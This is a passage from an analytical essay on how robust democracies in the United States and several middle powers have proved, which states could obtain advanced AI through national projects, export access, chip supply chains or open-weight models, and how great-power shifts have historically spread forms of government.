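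The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. It reports 21 recoveries since 1994, five of them too recent to judge, which leaves two successes out of 16, or 12.5%. The published 10.5% is two out of 19. The difference hardly matters, but the test is strict. It treats a fall of 0.05 as failure, which is half of what V-Dem requires before it records a decline, and many of the countries that failed were still democracies five years later. The study shows that recovered democracies are unstable, but not that nine in ten become autocracies again.

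Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for this instability. Autocratic leaders leave behind laws, loyal judges and loyal officials that their successors can't easily remove by legal means. The politicians who replace them often find the extra powers useful and keep them. And foreign governments spend less money and apply less pressure to support democracy than they did in the 1990s. Zambia illustrates the second problem. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise of lawful rule, and his government has since obstructed opposition parties. V-Dem moved Zambia back into the autocratic category in 2025.

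American democracy has followed the same pattern without breaking down. Its liberal democracy score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term, then recovered about half of that loss before the current decline began. V-Dem's brief, published in the month of his second inauguration, still listed the United States, Brazil and Poland as recent examples of democracies that had avoided breakdown.

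### South Korea

Of the five countries considered here, South Korea faced the most sudden test and responded the fastest. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within about three hours, 190 members had entered the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law. The opposition already had a majority, but 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with it. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. In February 2026, a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

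The legislature stopped Yoon's attempt, although Boese and colleagues found no general benefit from strong legislatures. One likely explanation is that a legislature restrains a president mainly when his opponents control it or some of his own party will vote against him, and an average across all legislatures would hide that effect. Resistance was also easier because soldiers at the door of parliament made it clear what was happening, whereas most modern declines consist of many small and arguably legal steps.

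South Korea's courts and legislature had already removed one president, Park Geun-hye, in 2017. V-Dem records a second decline that ended in 2023 and says the country was close to qualifying as a recovery again by the end of 2025. The repeated crises suggest that South Korea is not very good at preventing them, but it has recovered from them better than almost any other democracy.

### Brazil

In Brazil, the courts did the most to protect democracy. Jair Bolsonaro spent much of his presidency claiming that the voting machines were unreliable. An independent electoral court ran the 2022 election, published the result within hours and defended it when he lost narrowly to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Bolsonaro had also discussed with his military commanders a plan to stay in power, but the heads of the army and air force refused to take part. His supporters stormed the Congress, the Supreme Court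 and the presidential palace in January 2023. The electoral court barred him from office that year. The Supreme Court later convicted him of attempting a coup, and he began his prison sentence in November 2025.

Voters and politicians mattered too, since Lula ran as the head of a nine-party coalition. The recovery is less secure than the convictions suggest. Bianchi and colleagues point out that many Brazilians still believe the 2022 election was rigged, and that candidates Lula supported did badly in the 2024 local elections. V-Dem's score for Brazil rose by 0.16 between 2022 and the end of 2025, but that was before the October 2026 presidential election, which Nord and colleagues had expected to be decisive.

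### Poland

Poland's courts could not play the same role because the Law and Justice party had taken control of the most important one, the Constitutional Tribunal. After winning power in 2015, the party refused to recognize judges the previous parliament had appointed to the tribunal and put its own in their place. It also gave a government minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. But elections remained competitive enough that three opposition groups won a joint majority under Donald Tusk in October 2023.

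Tusk's government has struggled to repair the damage by legal means. The Tribunal has blocked its changes to the media, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed its plans for the Tribunal. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, narrowly won the presidential election in June 2025, so the threat of a veto remains. At the end of 2025, Poland's score was 0.23 higher than in 2022 but still lower than in 2015. If Law and Justice returns to government after the parliamentary election due in 2027, Poland's recovery will have lasted four years.

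### Hungary

In Hungary, no domestic institution stopped the decline. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution without any other party's agreement. It then filled the constitutional court, redrew the electoral districts and brought most of the media under friendly ownership. Hungary's score on the liberal index fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, the largest drop of any country on V-Dem's current list of declining democracies.

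Hungary's united opposition lost to Viktor Orbán in 2022. Orbán had been in office for sixteen years when Péter Magyar, a former insider in Orbán's party, Fidesz, defeated him in April 2026, and Orbán conceded. Magyar's party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority, helped by the electoral system Fidesz had designed, which gives a large bonus to the biggest party.

The result gives Magyar enough votes to change the constitution, which Tusk lacks. Orbán misused the same power, so Hungary will be a good test of whether winners give up the advantages they inherit. V-Dem's brief found that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years. Hungarian voters were still able to remove their government after a decline that long, but it is not yet clear whether they can restore the democracy they had before.

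### The United States

Congress, with Republicans in control of both houses, failed to stop the decline of American democracy in 2025. The decline was unusually fast. By V-Dem's scores, Orbán took more than four years to do as much damage in Hungary, and Narendra Modi took about ten in India.

The courts have done more to constrain the administration. Opponents had filed over 600 lawsuits against it by early 2026, and four federal judges ruled against its orders punishing law firms that had worked for Trump's opponents. The Supreme Court has ruled both for and against the administration. It ruled against Trump's tariffs, after which he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. But it also let the administration withhold money that Congress had approved, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* it removed legal protections for the heads of independent agencies. In Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey,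 at least three-quarters of the political scientists considered *Slaughter* a threat to democracy, and at least three-quarters said the same of *Louisiana v. Callais*, which limited the drawing of electoral districts where minorities are the majority. V-Dem's rating for judicial constraints in the United States at the end of 2025 was the country's lowest since 1900 but still high by world standards.

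The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first national test of whether voters could still act as a check. The contest was not entirely fair, because several states had redrawn their districts mid-decade to help one party. Only 4% of Bright Line Watch's experts thought that district boundaries favoured neither side, but 82% were confident before the vote that officials across the country would count the ballots properly. The Democrats won, as Reuters reported that week. The result showed that the governing party could still lose an election. It is weaker evidence about public opinion, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms.

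A party that wins a chamber of Congress also gains control of its committees, which can demand documents and call officials to testify. That could restore some of the oversight that disappeared in 2025. But the party can't remove the president on its own, because conviction in the Senate takes a two-thirds majority. South Korea's experience suggests that this would require a sizeable revolt in the president's own party. Trump's term runs until January 2029. The successful reversals in Brazil, Poland and Hungary all came when voters replaced the head of government, so the 2028 election matters more than the one just held.

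### How far "more robust than the US" holds

The table applies the predictors to the United States and to ten middle powers that are clearly democracies: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

| Predictor | United States | The ten middle powers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Highest of the eleven | All far above Przeworski's threshold | Slightly the US |
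| Age of democracy | Elections since 1789, equal voting rights since 1965 | From the 19th century (Canada) to the 1990s (Taiwan) | US over South Korea and Taiwan, unclear for the rest |
| Form of government | Presidential | Seven parliamentary, South Korea presidential, France and Taiwan mixed | Middle powers, weakly |
| Polarization | High and rising for decades | Lower in most, high in South Korea | Most middle powers |
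| Democratic neighbours | Many | Many in Europe, fewer in East Asia | None overall |
| Decline under way at the end of 2025 | Yes, since 2024 | Only in the UK (since 2021) and Italy (since 2022) | Eight of the ten |
| Earlier decline since 2000 | Yes, from 2016 | South Korea | Most middle powers |

The United States' wealth is less of an advantage than it appears. All eleven countries are so far above the old income threshold that extra wealth probably adds little, and income seems to matter mainly before a decline starts.

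The age of American democracy is also open to question. Nord and colleagues note that most analysts date real American democracy from 1965, when the Voting Rights Act gave Black citizens in the South effective access to the vote. Counting from then, it is younger than democracy in West Germany, Italy or Japan. Boese and colleagues use a measure that gives partial credit for earlier years, which puts the United States ahead of the post-war democracies, but by less than two centuries of elections would suggest.

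The evidence on polarization is fairly clear. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured how much more warmly people in twelve rich democracies felt about their own party than about others over four decades. The gap grew fastest in the United States and shrank in several other countries, including Germany. The American two-party system adds to the danger. Nord and colleagues call the United States the only recent case in which an anti-pluralist movement took over one of the parties in a rigid two-party system. In Germany or the Netherlands, a similar movement would normally have to share power with parties that could bring the government down.

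The decline since 2024 is the strongest reason to think American democracy is less robust. Rich, old democracies are usually safest at the first stage, avoiding decline altogether, and the United States has already failed there. It has also declined twice within a decade, and an earlier decline is one of the better predictors of another. About four in five declining democracies break down, but that rate would be a bad forecast for the United States, which started from a high level of democracy and has functioning courts. In July, Bright Line Watch asked experts what American government would be like in 2032. They gave a 27% chance to unfair elections with weak checks and an 8% chance to leaders whom voters can't remove, which together make about one chance in three that elections will no longer be fair. The true risk may well be lower, because these experts are usually pessimistic and made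 the forecast before the midterms, but it would still be extraordinarily high for such a rich country.

Most of the middle powers have a cleaner record partly because nobody has tested them. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have not recently had a head of government who set out to escape the courts and the legislature. Their institutions may keep such people out of office, which would be a form of robustness, or they may have been lucky so far. In Germany, the far-right AfD came second in the 2025 election with about a fifth of the vote. The other parties had already moved to protect the Constitutional Court by writing its structure into the constitution, so changing it now takes two-thirds of parliament.

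Britain has much weaker protection. A party can win a large majority of seats with a third of the vote, as Labour did in 2024, and no court can strike down an act of parliament. A British government that wanted to do what Orbán did would need only a simple majority. France has a powerful presidency, which is next up for election in 2027, and the far-right National Rally reached the final round of the last two presidential elections.

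Davidson's claim therefore holds best for Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which have strong scores, parliamentary government and no decline under way. South Korea also has a good case, but for a different reason, since it is the only one of the ten to have defeated an open attempt to seize power. The claim probably holds for Taiwan's domestic politics too, though Taiwan also faces a military threat from China. The claim is plausible for France but could look wrong within a year, and the evidence for Britain and Italy is too mixed to support it. It is false for India and Indonesia, which V-Dem no longer counts as democracies. Six or seven countries can fairly be called "many", but they are all rich American allies, and their record comes from a period when every government still depended on its citizens' work and taxes.

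## Which states could hold advanced AI, and how democratic they are

The more durable middle-power democracies support Davidson's argument only if they, rather than less democratic states, obtain advanced AI. A state outside the US and China could do so by training its own frontier model, sharing in a joint one, securing access to foreign models, bargaining with a scarce input such as chipmaking equipment, or running open-weight models on its own machines. Many governments are trying something like this. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects.

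### A national frontier model

Abecassis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no mid-sized economy could overcome the barriers to developing frontier AI on its own, and the spending gap has grown since. They expected American companies to invest over $300 billion in AI infrastructure that year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that just five of those companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

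National projects are tiny in comparison, and some don't aim at the frontier. Japan's Noetra has 44 investors and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips to train models for robots and factories. South Korea produced eight of the notable models Epoch AI listed for 2025, compared with 59 for the US and 35 for China. Brookings finds that striking for a country with so few resources, but doesn't claim that the Korean models match the best ones. France's Mistral still develops models but has expanded into hosting other companies' models and selling computing capacity.

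The European Union hopes to catch up by building large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories. It announced the plan in February 2025 and opened a tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The EU and its member states will contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares the EU's progress with that of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas. Stargate received its first chips in June 2025, the same month the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. By December Stargate was running an estimated 100,000 chips, and the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals.

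The Gulf monarchies could afford much more than Europe has offered, since their sovereign wealth funds hold several trillion dollars. They would still need American chips, and they would have to compete with American laboratories for researchers.

### A joint project

Anton Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together.

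| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, a little over 3,000 people | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies' teams and technology | $25 billion |
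| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht claims only that they are of the right order of magnitude, and one of them doesn't follow from his assumptions. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but paying them the $5–8 million a year he proposes would cost less than $5 billion over four years. An error in the price or number of chips would change the total far more. The EU's gigafactory budget, about $35 billion, would cover roughly an eighth of the chips and data centres.

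Leicht thinks the coalition could find the money, since Germany alone has taken on debt packages of a similar size. He is more worried about depending on the United States. Nvidia is an American company, and a government that restricts its country's best models is unlikely to keep allowing exports of the chips others would need to build equivalents. The project would also depend on American coding agents at first, because agents already do much of the work in a leading laboratory. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models.

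To deter Washington from blocking the chips, he proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Leicht calls this highly risky, partly because the members would use up leverage that could otherwise help them get access to American models.

Washington could also buy off members one at a time. Japan, South Korea and the UK need American security guarantees, so Leicht doubts they would reliably join. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. Elections are another weak point. Leicht thinks it would take the $80 billion for voters and industries to keep elected governments committed for long enough. An autocracy could probably spend much less.

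Leicht expects none of this to happen. He also argues against a cheaper version, in which the coalition would settle for a model some months behind the frontier. If Washington kept the best models to itself and those models determined economic and military strength, a second-best model would offer little protection. If Washington kept selling its best models, middle powers could buy them and spend the savings on putting them to use. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) therefore advises middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments.

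That argument does not account for access that is available but unreliable or expensive. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier because the future is so uncertain and the model would keep the market competitive and leave its owners with more options. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said Washington would resist this kind of proposal, since American companies would have only about four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it. Someone who co-wrote an earlier plan for a "CERN for AI" commented on Silicon Continent that he had moved away from publicly funded competition at the frontier, though he was also sceptical of relying on open models.

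### Guaranteed access to foreign models

Buying access to a model costs far less than building one, but the US government can quickly take that access away. In June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Leicht believes the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and barely considered the effect on allies.

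Other restrictions followed within weeks. According to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*, OpenAI said on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. On the same day, Anthropic said it had permission to release Mythos 5 to a small approved group. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for its Mythos model, at first had only American participants, and ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) reports that only a few allied countries, including the UK, could initially run evaluations.

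The published rules are much milder than this. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the president's June order provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days and expressly creates no licensing requirement. But the detailed framework that followed is secret. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear whether it prohibits sharing models with foreign governments. Because middle powers can't read the framework, their access is hardly guaranteed.

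The equal commercial terms that Davidson recommends would not have protected middle powers in June, because American companies lost access to the models too, and no contract with Anthropic can override an order from the US government. He also suggests hosting data centres, but that would help only partly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model in a local data centre needs frequent updates to stay competitive, so the host would fall behind if the updates stopped. Davidson's most drastic proposal in his Forethought essay, meant for a later stage, is to give allies kill switches on American data centres, to use if the US withdrew access. This would give the US a reason to keep its promise of access, but it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to it.

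Access to chips is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule exempts customers with headquarters in the United States, so a Brazilian company may need a licence for chips that an American company could install in Brazil without one. The US government's stated reason for choosing these countries was the risk that chips would be diverted to China, not how the countries are governed. Brazil's democracy score is higher than that of the United States, and the other four countries score between 0.30 and 0.36.

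The same rule restricts data centres in third countries that rent significant computing power to companies from China and other states under a US arms embargo. A middle power that hosts American chips therefore can't freely decide who uses them.

China, which Davidson describes as an alternative supplier, is also tightening its rules. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would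 apply when a company deploys abroad a model that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use such a model online through its provider. A foreign army would prefer a model deployed abroad, because Beijing could cut off online access.

The Chinese draft is less severe than the American directive of June. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant who stresses that in most cases control does not mean a ban. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the final list may differ. Even so, the American and Chinese governments, which middle powers might play off against each other, now both claim the right to decide which AI leaves their countries.

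Washington may also try to stop its partners from dealing with both the US and China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends hedging, meaning a mix of AI from different countries, as one of four strategies. But Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling recipients that they can't combine membership in Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Pax Silica is an American-led supply-chain group that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. Reuters reported on the draft in August but could not establish whether the department would ever send it.

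Access therefore tends to go to governments that the US or China finds useful, whether or not they are democratic. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and the AI organisation that China launched in July.

### Scarce inputs

Outside the two leading countries, democracies control most of the inputs that are hard to replace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korea is a leading producer of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment. All four countries score at least 0.70 on the Liberal Democracy Index, so this route favours democracies more clearly than any other. But a state that controls an input still has to trade it for models or chips to become AI-capable.

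The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML, Europe's strongest monopoly, has given Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and has attracted more American pressure, because the US can retaliate over security, trade or finance. American export rules also apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology.

guywj would have the middle powers pool their inputs and bargain for access together before they consider building a model. If the coalition held, it could go on to Leicht's project. If Washington broke it up, the members would have learned cheaply that the $500 billion version would have failed too. This seems a better order than starting with the model, since both plans depend on the same unity. Brookings warns against using these inputs as threats at all, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers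 want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides.

The advantage may not last, either. Chatham House says it is unclear which companies will hold such positions in the 2030s, and notes that governments can lose promising ones early. Google, for example, bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for a little over $500 million.

### Open-weight models

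Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a state to obtain advanced AI, and the hardest to block. Neither the United States nor China seems about to end their release. The secret American framework explicitly leaves open models alone once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), although the administration has other ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. China's draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

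Open models lag behind the frontier, however, and Leicht expects the gap to grow. Their developers learn partly by studying the best models on the market and training on their output, which they can't do with models reserved for the US government and a few approved buyers. The leading laboratories, meanwhile, use their best models to build the next ones.

A downloaded model also needs powerful computers. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI development, and that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres other organisations use for AI work. Open weights don't in themselves favour any type of government, but a state's computing power limits what it can do with them, and the Gulf autocracies have more computing power than most democracies.

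### Energy and speed

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Electricity prices and taxes mattered less than how long the centre took to start operating. In the US, a one-year delay cost about $550 million on a project worth roughly $10 billion. The United Arab Emirates ranked first and the US second. Construction typically took 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the US, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

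The Emirates are fast partly because officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas most democracies require projects to go through grid studies, get permits and wait in a queue. Democracies can also build quickly. The US is nearly as fast as the Emirates, largely because its developers often generate power on site. If American projects slipped by a year, the US would fall to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada are among the world's more democratic countries, so delays in the US would not push companies only towards autocracies.

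War could also end the Gulf's lead. The ranking leaves out the US-Israeli war with Iran, which disrupted Emirati ports and made insurance much more expensive. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in the Emirates. In a scenario with a long war, the Emirates drop to sixth place, 7.8% behind the US, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is very uncertain.

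The Gulf states are strong in energy and capital, while the democracies have more of the researchers and nearly all the supply-chain positions. In principle the democracies are in the stronger position, because capital moves easily and a state can't quickly create another ASML. But their assets are spread across a dozen countries that would have to act together, while the Emirates need only a deal with the United States. The United States therefore largely decides whether the Gulf becomes AI-capable. The November chip rule also restored an older licence requirement for groups of countries that have in the past included the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

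### What moving compute does to the democratic average

The effect of these routes on the spread of democracy can be put into rough numbers. Multiply each country's Liberal Democracy Index score by its share of world compute and add up the results. This compute-weighted average shows how democratic the governments are where the world's AI computing power sits. When compute moves from one country to another, the average changes by:

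change = share moved × (recipient's score − loser's score)

The table applies this to ten percentage points of world compute, using the 2025 scores from Nord and colleagues.

| Ten points move | Calculation | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| From the US (0.57) to a state scoring 0.78, such as Germany | 0.10 × (0.78 − 0.57) | +0.021 |
| From the US to a state scoring 0.08, such as the UAE | 0.10 × (0.08 − 0.57) | −0.049 |
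| From China (0.04) to a state scoring 0.78 | 0.10 × (0.78 − 0.04) | +0.074 |
| From China to a state scoring 0.08 | 0.10 × (0.08 − 0.04) | +0.004 |

The average democracy score rises when share moves from a less democratic country to a more democratic one. A shift from the US to the Emirates lowers the average more than twice as much as an equal shift to Germany raises it, because the US score is much closer to Germany's than to the Emirates'. If the US lost ten percentage points of share to the two countries together, the average would rise only if Germany gained more than seven of them. Almost any shift away from China would raise the average, but China holds only about 10% of the total.

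Changes in American democracy have a much larger effect. The US has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so the fall in its score from 0.75 to 0.57 during 2025 lowered the average by about 0.13. Offsetting that would require moving around 62 of America's 72 percentage points of compute to countries like Germany. If the US still had its 2023 score of 0.79, moving compute to Germany would lower the average very slightly.

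Ten points is also more than the democracies are expected to gain soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's compute, Europe about 5%, and all other countries except the US about 11%, which would leave the US with roughly 69%.

The calculation has several limits. It assigns compute to the country where it is located, even when an American company owns it. Germany can tax and regulate a Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt, but this doesn't give it control of the models. A state's power also isn't proportional to its compute. In the Europe 2031 forecast, Europe's 5% amounts to 21 gigawatts, which implies a world total of about 420. Leicht's project would need 5–6 gigawatts, a little over 1% of that, and would raise the average by only about 0.003. That figure greatly understates the change if the project worked, because it would create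 another AI power.

The scores are uncertain too. Given V-Dem's uncertainty margins for Germany and the US, the gain of 0.021 could be roughly 0.014 to 0.028. More seriously, the calculation assumes that countries keep their present scores after they acquire advanced AI. The average can also be the same whether everything depends on one country or many countries hold the same total.

V-Dem publishes a similar average weighted by GDP. As economic power has spread, this average has fallen by more than 36%, from a peak of 0.60 in 2000 to about 0.38. Part of the fall came from declining scores in large economies, above all the United States in 2025. China's growth will also have lowered the average by moving a larger share of world output to a country that scores 0.04. Nord and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

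The compute-weighted average is higher, between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on which countries hold the 18% of compute outside the US and China. It is higher because the US has a much larger share of the world's compute than of world GDP, while China has a smaller one. If compute spread until every country's share matched its share of world GDP, the compute-weighted average would fall to the GDP-weighted one, about 0.38. Distributing AI more widely in proportion to economic size would therefore put more of it under autocratic governments than today. For the average to rise, the compute that leaves the US would have to go mostly to a fairly short list of democracies, which includes several of the slowest builders.

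## How powerful states change other countries' governments

The compute-weighted average treats each country's democracy score as fixed. But when a great power has suddenly risen or fallen, countries across whole regions have sometimes changed their form of government within a few years. If that still happens, a shift in who holds advanced AI could change how other countries are governed, including those with no AI of their own.

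### Shocks and waves

Seva Gunitsky has developed this idea furthest. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), he argues that hegemonic shocks, which are sudden changes in the ranking of the great powers, shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019) discuss his later book *Aftershocks* in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* and illustrate the three mechanisms he proposes.

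A rising power can impose its own system by force (coercion), as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in the late 1940s. A great war temporarily makes this easier, because occupying other countries becomes less difficult and seems more legitimate. A rising power can also use trade and aid to reward governments that adopt its system (inducement). The standard example is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States financed Western Europe's recovery. People abroad may also copy a successful power unprompted (emulation). They can't easily tell which system works best in ordinary times, but a sudden victory or collapse seems to make it clear.

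After the First World War, powerful states changed other countries' governments mainly through emulation. The United States did little to promote democracy in Europe, yet more than a dozen new states there adopted democratic institutions. In the 1930s, Germany recovered quickly while the United States was still in the Depression, and fascism gained prestige at democracy's expense. Germany never became more powerful than the United States, so foreigners' beliefs about the two systems seem to have mattered more than the two countries' actual power.

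These waves rarely last. *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (Gunitsky, 2014) compares them to stock market bubbles, because a shock briefly makes reform attractive even in countries that can't sustain it. Then the outside pressure eases, the coalition that removed the old rulers splits, and the surviving autocrats learn how to avoid being removed themselves. People who rose up because uprisings had worked elsewhere may also find that conditions in their own country are different.

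Some waves, such as the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab Spring of 2011, spread from neighbour to neighbour and have nothing to do with great powers. Gunitsky explains the difference with an image from Max Weber, in which people in a street may all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain or because they see others doing it. Both kinds of cause were present in 1989. Soviet leaders gave up the policy of using force to keep communists in power in Eastern Europe, and then people in each country took courage from the others.

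### How large the effect was

Gunitsky measures power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, military spending, troop numbers, energy use, and iron and steel production. He calculates the American share of the leading states' power each year from 1900 to 2000 and tests whether a change in that share predicts other countries' scores on Polity, a democracy scale from -10 to 10. *Robustness Checks*, the statistical supplement to his article, covers 7,144 country-years and controls for each country's income, growth, history and neighbours, and for the proportion of democracies in the world.

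The estimated effect of a one-year change in the American share is 2.56, with a standard error of 0.70. If the share runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the estimates suggests, a gain of ten percentage points in one year would raise the average country's score by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one country in forty moving ten points towards democracy. The same gain spread over five years would raise the average score by about a third of a point. These effects are small, though they may leave out the part of a wave that the controls attribute to democratic neighbours.

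The supplement also includes tests for the autocratic powers. A rise in the Soviet share of power was associated with a fall in democracy two to four times as large as the increase associated with an equal American gain. Gains by Nazi Germany were also associated with a fall in democracy, but that result is based on only about 520 country-years and is clear only when Gunitsky measures power over five years.

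The 7,144 observations provide less independent evidence than it might seem, because the American share has only one value a year. That gives about a hundred distinct values, and most of the big changes came in a handful of crises. Gunitsky's standard errors account for repeated observations of the same country, but not for every country experiencing the same shock in the same year, so the results look more certain than they are.

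Güner's *Polarity, Polarization, and Democracy* tests whether countries were more democratic between 1946 and 2000 when power was concentrated in fewer states. The estimated effect of concentration is unclear in one version of the model, negative in another and positive in the third. In all three, countries were more democratic in years when more power shifted between states. But much of the shift in that period came from the Soviet collapse, so this result may reflect the same events as Gunitsky's final case. There is no good statistical evidence that having more great powers is in itself good or bad for democracy.

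### Whether 1989 fits

In the roundtable, Kyle Lascurettes objects that Gunitsky's timing is wrong for the end of the Cold War. On Gunitsky's index, the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s and slipped only slightly by 1988. The steepest drop came between 1990 and 1992, after most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen. Lascurettes concludes that their fall may have caused much of the Soviet decline, rather than the reverse.

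Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but replies that he set out to explain its effects on other countries. That is a fair defence for Africa, where autocracies fell in the early 1990s, but it doesn't explain Eastern Europe, where the governments fell first. The most important change there was Moscow's decision not to use its power, which a theory based on power alone leaves out. The episode still shows that a great power can hold other countries' governments in place.

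The index also gave too much weight to steel and soldiers, putting the Soviet Union ahead in 1985, and it would completely miss a shock that came from AI. David Edelstein, another reviewer, asks how anyone could recognize a hegemonic shock while it was happening. Gunitsky answers that gradual change doesn't count. He expects China's rise to spread the country's form of government only if the rise becomes sudden, perhaps through an economic crisis that discredits democracy.

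### What the leading powers want

*Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) offers a theory of when great powers support democracy abroad. In this theory, an autocratic power prefers client states run by dictators, because they are less likely than elected governments to change sides and won't inspire the autocratic power's own citizens to demand democracy. In 1820 the Holy Alliance of conservative European monarchies agreed to reverse revolutions, by force if necessary, and over the next three decades its members put down liberal uprisings from Naples to Hungary.

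Voters in a powerful democracy like to see democracy spread, but an election in a poor, divided country may bring hostile revolutionaries to power. The powerful democracy can accept that risk if no rival power would support the revolutionaries. When such a rival exists, the democracy tends to back friendly dictators in poor countries and support democracy only in richer ones, where revolution is unlikely. American policy in the Cold War fits this pattern. The United States preferred to keep the generals in power in South Korea in 1980 but strongly supported the transition to democracy in 1987, when the country was much richer.

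Boix tests the theory on all sovereign states from 1820 to 2000 by asking whether income has a stronger effect on democracy under some international orders than under others. Larger numbers in the table mean a stronger effect. Doubling a country's income adds about 0.7 times the number shown to its democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| International order | Years | Level of democracy | Becoming a democracy | Avoiding breakdown |
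|---|---|---|---|---|
| All great powers democratic | 1918–32, 1991–2000 | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.060 |
| Rival democratic and autocratic blocs | 1933–90 | 0.104 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Alliances that mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Autocratic powers dominant | until 1848 | -0.027 | -0.012 | -0.027 |

When the great powers were split into rival blocs, higher income protected existing democracies almost as well as it did when all the great powers were democratic, but it did less than half as much to create new ones. Nearly all the democracies of 1960 were still democratic in 1990, while many middle-income autocracies became democratic only after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Missing Variable*, a paper on the post-communist transitions, likewise argues that the two-bloc system had limited which transitions were possible in both East and West.

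Boix's categories cover only a few eras, which differed in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of great-power politics. It does suggest that a return to blocs would harm the spread of democracy more than the durability of existing democracies.

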